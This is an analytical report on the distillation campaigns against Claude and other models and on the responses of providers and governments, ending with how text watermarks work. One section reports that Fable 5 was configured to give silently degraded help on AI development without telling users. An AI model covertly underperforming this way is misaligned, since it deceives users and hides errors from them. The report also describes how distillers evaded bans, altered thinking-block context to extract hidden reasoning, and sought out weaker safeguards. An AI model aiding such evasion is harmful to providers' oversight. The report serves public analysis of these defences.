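A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts would miss many of these campaigns. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is about 5.6 requests per account per day, which is well within ordinary use for an office worker. By contrast, Alibaba's campaign at its peak generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock.

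| Campaign | Traffic | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspected distillers | 16,000 prompts in 2 days | 4,000 | 2 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | 5.6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, from the June letter | over 28.8 million in 45 days | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu's data cleaning | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | 280 |
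| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | 860 |

These rough averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Moonshot had replaced each of its accounts after a single day, each would have sent about 56 requests. Even that would be normal for a programmer using a coding agent, which may query the model at every step of a task. The high figures aren't conclusive either, because a legitimate customer, such as a shop that runs its customer service on Claude, could send far more than 860 requests a day from one account.

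Connections between accounts reveal a campaign. In February Anthropic said that the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It also published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, written to make Claude act as an expert data analyst and ground its insights in real data. Thousands of honest customers must have written similar prompts, but Anthropic became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

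Distillers can also hide these connections. Many buy access from proxy services, which spread requests across many accounts on Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When labs share accounts, it is also harder to tell which lab sent a request. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

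Anthropic gives no false positive rate in either report, and even a low rate could mean that most flagged accounts are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has ten million accounts and distillers control 25,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in five flagged accounts would belong to a distiller.

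Checking for shared payment cards would clear most of the innocent accounts, since few people share a card with hundreds of other users. It would not clear a student who isn't training a rival model but broke Anthropic's access rules by buying cheap access from the same proxy service as a lab.

### Answers that come without a contract

Many people are like that student. Zilan Qian reports in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that the proxy services, known in China as "transfer stations", advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. They sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price, and their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper on these unofficial resellers, explains that researchers use them because providers block some regions, including China, and because official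 prices can be too high for a student.

Some of the discount comes from tricks such as collecting free sign-up credits in bulk or dividing one subscription among several users. According to Uren, the resellers also save their customers' prompts and Claude's answers and sell them to Chinese labs for distillation. Anthropic says SenseTime was one of the buyers and used transcripts from third-party vendors in its training data.

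A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need a Claude account. Its legal position is much the same as that of the stranger who copied algebra solutions from a forum, except that the lab paid for them. The student agreed, at most, to the reseller's terms, and only the reseller accepted Anthropic's, probably under a false name. The exchange in Anthropic's logs is a student's genuine request for help with her code, and the logs don't record the transcript's later sale.

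According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller. The service belongs to a shell company that doesn't disclose its connection to MiniMax, and it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose is to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also make money from reselling Claude in China without training anything.

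Nobody has measured the size of the trade in transcripts. Qian writes only that the logs "may have become a commodity", and Anthropic gives no figure for SenseTime or MiniMax. The transcripts' quality is also uncertain. Uren notes that some resellers charge for a leading model but secretly use a cheaper one, so a lab could pay for Claude's answers and train on another model's.

Moonshot and DeepSeek did something similar to their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot took requests meant for Kimi, silently forwarded them to Claude, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The 5,380 accounts with their 5.6 requests a day were part of this scheme. They looked ordinary partly because real customers had written the requests.

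DeepSeek did the same with some people who used its models through outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. If these customers had accepted any terms, they were DeepSeek's. Anthropic's output restrictions would not have bound a customer who trained a small model on the answers, and the customer would have had no way of knowing that Claude was involved.

Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models, then replayed the conversations through Claude to produce better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending.

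Anthropic learned a good deal about these companies' customers from the requests the companies forwarded to it. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese army, asked what they thought was Kimi whether a person in surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live database credentials through DeepSeek. The forwarding is embarrassing for Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it also shows how closely Anthropic can examine what passes through its service.

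### Checking the accusations

In February Anthropic said that among its reasons for attributing the activity to each lab were network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' sightings of the same activity on their platforms. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans.

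If Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, the records are good evidence of who sent the prompts but weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. Many Chinese engineers use Claude through proxies to write code, and some of them presumably work at AI labs. A match with an employee's profile therefore doesn't show whether the prompts were for this kind of coding or for the company's own training programme.

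Anthropic may have better evidence than it has published. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic may have been able to read the relevant code in its own logs, which would be unusually direct evidence of training. But outsiders can't inspect those logs, and the September report gives less detail than the February one about how Anthropic identified each lab.

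OpenAI disclosed even less. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it didn't know whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this attribution. When he asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons". That's a legitimate reason, because a distiller who knew which signals OpenAI relied on could avoid them, but it means readers can't check the attribution.

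The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies' claims in a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, which accused six labs of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. All of the labs except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

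The advisory also has some odd details. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on the outputs of a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, while R1 came out at the beginning of that year. DeepSeek later released updates to V3, so the agencies may have confused the versions. Their list of Moonshot's sources includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is hardly theft.

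Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 15 July, is the most disputed case. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by covertly distilling models including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", noting that Fable had gone public on 1 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

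Xian's reply leaves out that 1 July was the day Fable came back after a government restriction. People had been able to use it before the restriction began, which was on 12 June according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A lab can also add new data in the final stages of training, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests how quickly a prepared lab can start collecting it. Xian's reply counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but two weeks might be enough to improve a nearly finished model.

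The agencies nevertheless repeated the claim in September, writing that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Anthropic's report offers little support for this. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic also says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The activity OpenAI reported is also weak evidence for the claim, because it peaked after K3's release.

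The Chinese government rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents the whole campaign as an attempt to recast a widely accepted technique as theft. Several AI researchers outside Moonshot made a similar complaint about the accusation over K3, and added that the US officials had offered no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

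Critics have also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) compared the company's February complaint with the $1.5 billion it had paid to settle a copyright case against it. That might make a judge less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect the question of who sent the prompts. Anthropic's stake in policy matters more in deciding how far to trust its account. The company supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for them.

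Large-scale extraction through fake accounts very probably happened. Three competing American companies reported it, and the market for such accounts operates in public. The claims that a particular lab was responsible, or that a particular model was trained on the answers, depend much more on trusting the company that makes them.

### How much distillation adds

The American accusers think distillation explains a lot of China's progress in AI. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also dismissed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. That accounting objection is fair, but it doesn't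 show how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without the data.

The volume of Claude's answers is a poor measure of how much they helped the labs. Billions of tokens is small next to the trillions that developers use to train a large model from scratch, so the answers can't have replaced that stage. They could still matter a great deal later in training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, which are the skills the campaigns targeted. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested, but its report doesn't include the experiments.

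On that evidence, distillation probably improved some of these models noticeably, but calling it "core" is probably too strong. The labs still had to design and train the underlying models, and some of the researchers who defended Kimi K3 pointed to its technical innovations. In February, Anthropic could attribute only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which makes it a weaker example for the accusers. DeepSeek may have got more from other providers or from resellers. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

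A lab could do much to settle the question by training two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing them. Only the accused labs could run this test on the models in dispute, and they have no reason to publish the result.

At the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk conceded that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models and testified that AI companies generally distil each other's. He had an obvious motive to make xAI's conduct sound normal, but he does run one of these companies, and the agencies say Chinese labs copied its model, Grok, among others. If he is right, distillation can't by itself explain why Chinese labs have kept up, because their American rivals benefit from it too.

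Other American companies have defended distillation in general terms. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called the technique essential for evaluating and improving models. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. They did not defend the use of stolen credit cards or fake accounts. Some of them have commercial reasons to want distillation to remain unrestricted. In August Meta released a model and said openly that its training had relied on distillation.

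Anthropic has named only Chinese labs, but this is weak evidence that American ones obey the ban on training on outputs. Any use of Claude from China already breaks Anthropic's rules, so its investigators have a reason to examine that traffic before they know its purpose. An American start-up can open an account in its own name and pay with its own card, and it will look like an ordinary customer unless it sends far more than a few thousand prompts a day.

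## How providers and governments responded, and with what effect

The most promising response so far is technical. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The US government has issued a memorandum and threatened sanctions, but as of the end of November 2026 it doesn't appear to have sanctioned any lab for distillation.

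Nobody designed these responses as experiments, and several of them overlapped, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

| Response in 2026 | What followed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of accounts | Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool | How much traffic the ban cost Alibaba |
| Anthropic guarded its Fable model against cyber misuse | Zhipu gave up on Fable and used other models | Only Anthropic has described the case |
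| Anthropic limited access to Claude's reasoning | Anthropic counted 90–99% less data harvested | Distillers may have become harder to detect |
| US providers strengthened their safeguards | Zhipu's next flagship model was late | Chip restrictions and ordinary delays |
| The White House issued a memorandum | A very large campaign against Claude continued | The measures needed time to work |
| US officials threatened sanctions | A campaign against OpenAI grew within days | It was already under way |

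### Bans and identity checks

Banning accounts is a provider's quickest remedy. Xu (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some within two hours of an attack. But distillers can easily replace accounts. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's main pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

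The move was so quick that the ban almost certainly caused it. Alibaba must have lost something, since every account needs an email address and a means of payment, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

Over a longer period, bans and bad publicity together don't seem to have driven anyone away. All three labs that Anthropic named in February appear again in its September report. There might have been even more distillation without the bans, though.

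When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This ought to work better than closing accounts one at a time, because a convincing identity is harder to replace than an email address. Anthropic's September report doesn't give figures for how many suspected accounts fail the check or how many honest customers leave rather than take it.

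Anthropic's refusal to sell in China has mostly moved the traffic elsewhere. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Because of the refusal, Chinese students and programmers also turn to the proxy services that supply labs with transcripts. If Anthropic sold to these users directly, the proxy services would have fewer transcripts to sell, but the labs could also sign up more easily.

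### A lab that gave up on one model

To improve the hacking skills of its GLM 5.3 model before release, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice challenges, which they needed a strong model to solve. According to Anthropic, they first tried Fable, its best generally available model, but eventually gave up because the model's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results. They then took solutions from another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, mainly to grade them.

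Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they judged the safeguards on those two models to be weaker. If that is true, it is unusually good evidence that a safeguard changed a distiller's behaviour, because it includes the distiller's own reasons. But it is a single case, and outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic strengthened Fable's cyber safeguards to make the model less useful for attacks. As a side effect, this made its hacking skills harder to copy, but the safeguards wouldn't have affected a lab that wanted to copy Fable's skill at drafting contracts.

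Zhipu still got its solutions, partly by using an older Anthropic model. A company that guards its best model therefore has to guard its older ones too, or stop selling them. Xu reports that Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise go wherever protection is weakest.

### Keeping Claude's reasoning out of reach

Distillers particularly want Claude's hidden reasoning, because it shows another model how to work through a problem. Xu reports that in a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems.

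The result is a good argument for giving customers summaries, which Anthropic now does. But Xu doesn't report how well the model did before this training. If it started at 40%, a lab could still get most of the benefit from summaries, but if it started at 70%, summaries would be nearly worthless to the lab. Summaries also give honest developers less information for working out why Claude made a mistake.

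Claude also has to be able to pick up its own reasoning in the next turn of a conversation, so the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer's program sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out a rule that the request fails unless the program returns the block with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Distillers had been altering the context they sent back with the block to expose the reasoning.

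On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule covers only API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of this abuse among them. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers everyone.

Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages. Suppose a start-up runs a customer-service agent that shortens old messages to reduce the cost of long conversations. If the start-up opened its account in September and uses Opus 5.5, requests with shortened messages now fail. It can let Claude continue without the earlier reasoning, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the start-up pays for. Otherwise, it has to rewrite its software or switch to Anthropic's own tool for shortening conversations. Unedited conversations are cheaper to process, which partly offsets these burdens. People who use Anthropic's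 own apps, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything.

The cut-off date lets Anthropic compare new and old accounts that use the same model. Few other comparisons on this subject come as close to an experiment. The comparison would still be imperfect, because distillers have a reason to move to older accounts.

On four of its recent models, Anthropic has also tied thinking blocks to the account that created them. It did this partly to make the effect of bans last longer, since a distiller that loses an account can't as easily continue from its harvested transcripts on a new one.

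Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. Xu reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. A coding agent can easily send a thousand requests in a day, so even a 0.1% rate would wrongly block a busy customer about once a day. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet this standard. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but honest customers also pay it when their requests are wrongly blocked.

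Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Distillers are paying customers unless they use stolen credit cards, so a provider that needs the income has a reason not to investigate them closely.

### Did distillers really get less?

Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 percent refers to the reduction in hidden reasoning that distillers extract. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens they extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The range is wide, since a lab that used to collect a million pages of reasoning would now get somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000.

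Such a large fall soon after new defences suggests that they worked, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller learned to look like an ordinary customer, its extraction would go uncounted and the safeguards would appear to have stopped it. Some labs may have moved to other providers, as Zhipu did. The figure also excludes final answers, which any customer can still save and train on.

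Some evidence comes from the distillers' side. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is true, the safeguards work, and distillation mattered more to Zhipu than some defenders of Chinese labs have suggested.

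That account comes from only one anonymous source, however, and AI models are often late for more ordinary reasons. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule came too late to explain why the model wasn't finished by then, but the same source said it could push the release into 2027. The safeguards may have delayed Zhipu, but the company has still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

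### When Fable 5 secretly gave worse help

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to use the product itself to enforce its ban on building competing models, without telling the customers affected. It disclosed this in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models and their safeguards. According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, including building the systems that train them and designing AI chips.

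Users can normally tell when one of Anthropic's safeguards has blocked a request. With this safeguard, Fable would keep answering, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. It hoped that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

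Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. The real share was probably lower, since companies that build AI tend to be heavy users, but it could still have been a substantial part of their work.

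Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. A silent safeguard's mistakes are also hard to correct. A chip engineer who gets a bad answer from Fable can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic degraded the answer deliberately, so she has no reason to appeal. She might not be building a competing model, because the safeguard was based on the subject of a question rather than the purpose forbidden by Anthropic's terms, and the same question about chip design can serve a rival lab or a university course.

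The protests led Anthropic to change the policy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". Anthropic said it would now send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell users each time. Developers using the API would also get a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this type of refusal altogether.

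Anthropic had a practical reason for the secrecy. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while it can target invisible ones more narrowly, so that they wrongly affect very few people. The visible version may therefore inconvenience more honest users than the secret one did, but it is still better for customers, because they can see what has happened and take the question elsewhere.

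There is no evidence on whether the silent version slowed any rival. It lasted only a few days, and on 12 June a government restriction interrupted access to Fable for other reasons. Although Anthropic wanted to hinder only a tiny share of its traffic, it gave everyone who uses Claude for AI research a reason to doubt the answers.

### The memorandum and the bill

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation (NSTM-4). In it, the office blamed foreign entities based mainly in China for industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government pledged to promote information sharing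 among US developers, help them detect unauthorised extraction, and work with them to hold those responsible to account.

The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described to senators in June happened to begin the day before the announcement and continued for another six weeks, so the announcement apparently didn't deter those behind it. The campaign is not good evidence of whether the promised help worked, because that help would have taken months to organise. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September was probably part of that effort.

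Congress has considered penalties. In April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House to protect closed-source models owned by American companies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities were extracting these models' capabilities and publish a list of attackers.

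Those attackers could then face blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. They could also be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, so other companies would need a licence to supply them with American technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at $35 million through 2031, which is very little for a federal programme (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). But the bill doesn't appear to have gone further. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

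A public list might achieve less than the sponsors hope. Anthropic publicly accused three labs in February, and they carried on. An official list would have more effect, but mainly because sanctions could follow.

A milder bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance to help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This could help smaller providers, which are less able than Anthropic to build their own defences.

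### Threats of sanctions

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he also said that the government was finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would be better evidence that a lab had trained on a model's outputs than a log of prompts, because they would be traces of the training itself. On 22 July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

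Moonshot had more reason than anyone to heed the threat that week. But the campaign against OpenAI, which OpenAI attributes at least partly to people working for Moonshot, kept growing until OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. This suggests that the threat didn't deter Moonshot, although the campaign had begun before the threat, a few days may be too short for a company to change course, and outsiders can't check the attribution.

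China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that it would take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It called the accusations baseless and hypocritical, and claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. It also noted that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Those start-ups could be a bigger obstacle to sanctions than the ministry's protests, because sanctions would hurt them directly.

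Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any lab on the Entity List over distillation. On 19 October the Treasury imposed sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists several investment funds linked to a Beijing investment manager, Qiji Chuangtan, but their entries don't mention distillation. In November Hansen was still calling for sanctions on the labs.

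Two of the accused labs were already on the Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over support for China's military. Zhipu had been on the list for well over a year when, according to Anthropic, it ran its campaigns against Claude. The listing can make it harder for a lab to get chips, but Anthropic already refused to sell to Zhipu, and the fake accounts got around that refusal.

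The success of technical defences may also have made sanctions less likely. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for government action.

### Should the law punish the fraud or the training?

Sokhansanj wants the government to act against fraudulent access without giving developers any rights over their models' outputs. The government would share information about fake accounts and proxy networks, and an exemption from competition law would let rival developers do the same. Prosecutors could use the hacking statute against people who evade a ban. He accepts that sanctions might have a place but expects them to work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

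He worries most about calling distillation theft. If the government treated it as trade-secret theft to punish Chinese labs, companies could use that definition in private lawsuits against American competitors. He would have a federal testing centre study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before Congress went further.

New evidence has weakened one part of his argument. In July he wrote that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, and that a trade-secret claim would look different if they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several labs had obtained it. This makes existing trade-secret laws more relevant to those labs, but it isn't a reason to create rights in ordinary answers, which Anthropic sells to every customer.

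The sponsors of H.R. 8283 want to punish labs that distill American models. Huizenga describes distillation as theft, and told a Michigan radio station that China is best at "basically stealing" technology, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Supporters also see the bill as a way to protect export controls, because a lab that can copy an American model needs fewer chips to catch up. Hansen argues that if copying became harder, American developers would have more time to make their models safe before Chinese labs caught up.

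Fedasiuk also favours sanctions, but he would impose them for industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation legal. He argues that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation, since any customer can turn saved answers into training data, and that a ban would protect two or three leading companies and harm everyone else. He expects stopping this fraud would slow Chinese progress without ending it. He and Sokhansanj agree on which conduct is wrong and differ mainly on how much sanctions would achieve.

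That shared position is more convincing than treating distillation as theft. But a lab that bought all its transcripts from resellers might never deceive an American company itself, so a rule against fraud would apply more easily to the resellers than to the lab.

A rule against distillation would cover the buyer too, but officials would have to prove what a model had learned from. The Pentagon may soon face a similar problem. Zhou describes a proposed section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the department from using Chinese models from a list of developers, or models substantially derived from them through distillation. A contractor that had trained its model on a Chinese model's answers could choose not to disclose it.

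November's chip rule may hurt Chinese labs more than any measure aimed at distillation. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anyone's model, so it gives them no reason to stop copying.

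ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly told its researchers in 2023 not to distil rivals' models, long before US officials threatened sanctions. Stan (2026) notes in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* that several smaller Chinese labs accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of anything, but the chip rule also restricts ByteDance's access to computing power.

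## Experiments on whether watermarks survive

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but a thorough rewrite usually removes enough of it that the detector misses it. In OpenAI's own tests, its detector found the company's new watermark in 92% of unedited passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. After OpenAI swapped a quarter of the words, the detector found the watermark in only 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

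### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to follow. A language model writes one token at a time, and it first gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. Before each choice, the watermarking software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random number generator, which makes a new split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often.

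Anyone with the key can rebuild each split later, without access to the model, and count how many tokens are green. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about half the time. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and g is 0.5. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, so the excess is 30, and dividing by √50, or about 7.1, gives z = 4.2. Human writing scores above 4 only about three times in 100,000. If rewriting cuts the green count to 110, z drops to 1.4. Human writing scores that high about 8% of the time, so the score no longer shows whether the text was watermarked.

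Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small open model wrote as continuations of news stories. The average passage had about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of 4.

Most of the misses were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised. After "Barack", the next token is nearly always "Obama", whether or not it is on the green list. Raising the scores of green tokens doesn't change that, and forcing a different word would ruin the sentence. Code and arithmetic have the same problem. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "2 + 2 =", where the company doesn't want a watermark to influence the next token.

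Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. With half the vocabulary green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach z = 4, while a 1,000-token text needs only about 56%.

### False alarms

At a threshold of 4, a platform that scanned 10 million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 300 of them. If the collection also held 1,000 watermarked texts and the detector caught every one, nearly a quarter of the flagged texts would be human-written.

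Companies have reported results at much higher false positive rates. OpenAI tested its detector at a target rate of 1%. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) reports 91–95% detection at 0.1%.

| False positive rate | Where it comes from | Human texts wrongly flagged out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.003% | Green-list scheme at z = 4 | 300 |
| 0.1% | Mistral's tests | 10,000 |
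| 1% | OpenAI's tests | 100,000 |

A looser threshold catches more edited text. A 200-token passage with 120 green tokens has z = 2.8, which is enough at a 1% false positive rate but well below a threshold of 4. A 1% rate may be fine for a researcher estimating how much of a website is machine-written, because the researcher can subtract the expected errors. But a school that checked 2,000 honest essays at that rate would wrongly suspect about 20 students. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes 1% as too high for many practical uses, including education.

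These rates also depend on human writing being unrelated to the lists, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name fifty times collects fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

### What the large providers use

Google's watermark for text, SynthID-Text, chooses words through a tournament. With three keys, for example, the model draws eight candidates for the next word from its normal probabilities, so likely words may appear several times. Each key assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1, based on the candidate itself and the few words before it. The candidates are paired, and under the first key a 1 beats a 0, with ties broken at random. The four winners compete under the second key and the last two under the third, and the final winner becomes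 the next word. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over the whole text, which gives about a half for unmarked writing and more for marked writing.

Averaged over all possible keys, the tournament leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average stays at 50%, but someone who knows which key was used can look for that key's bias.

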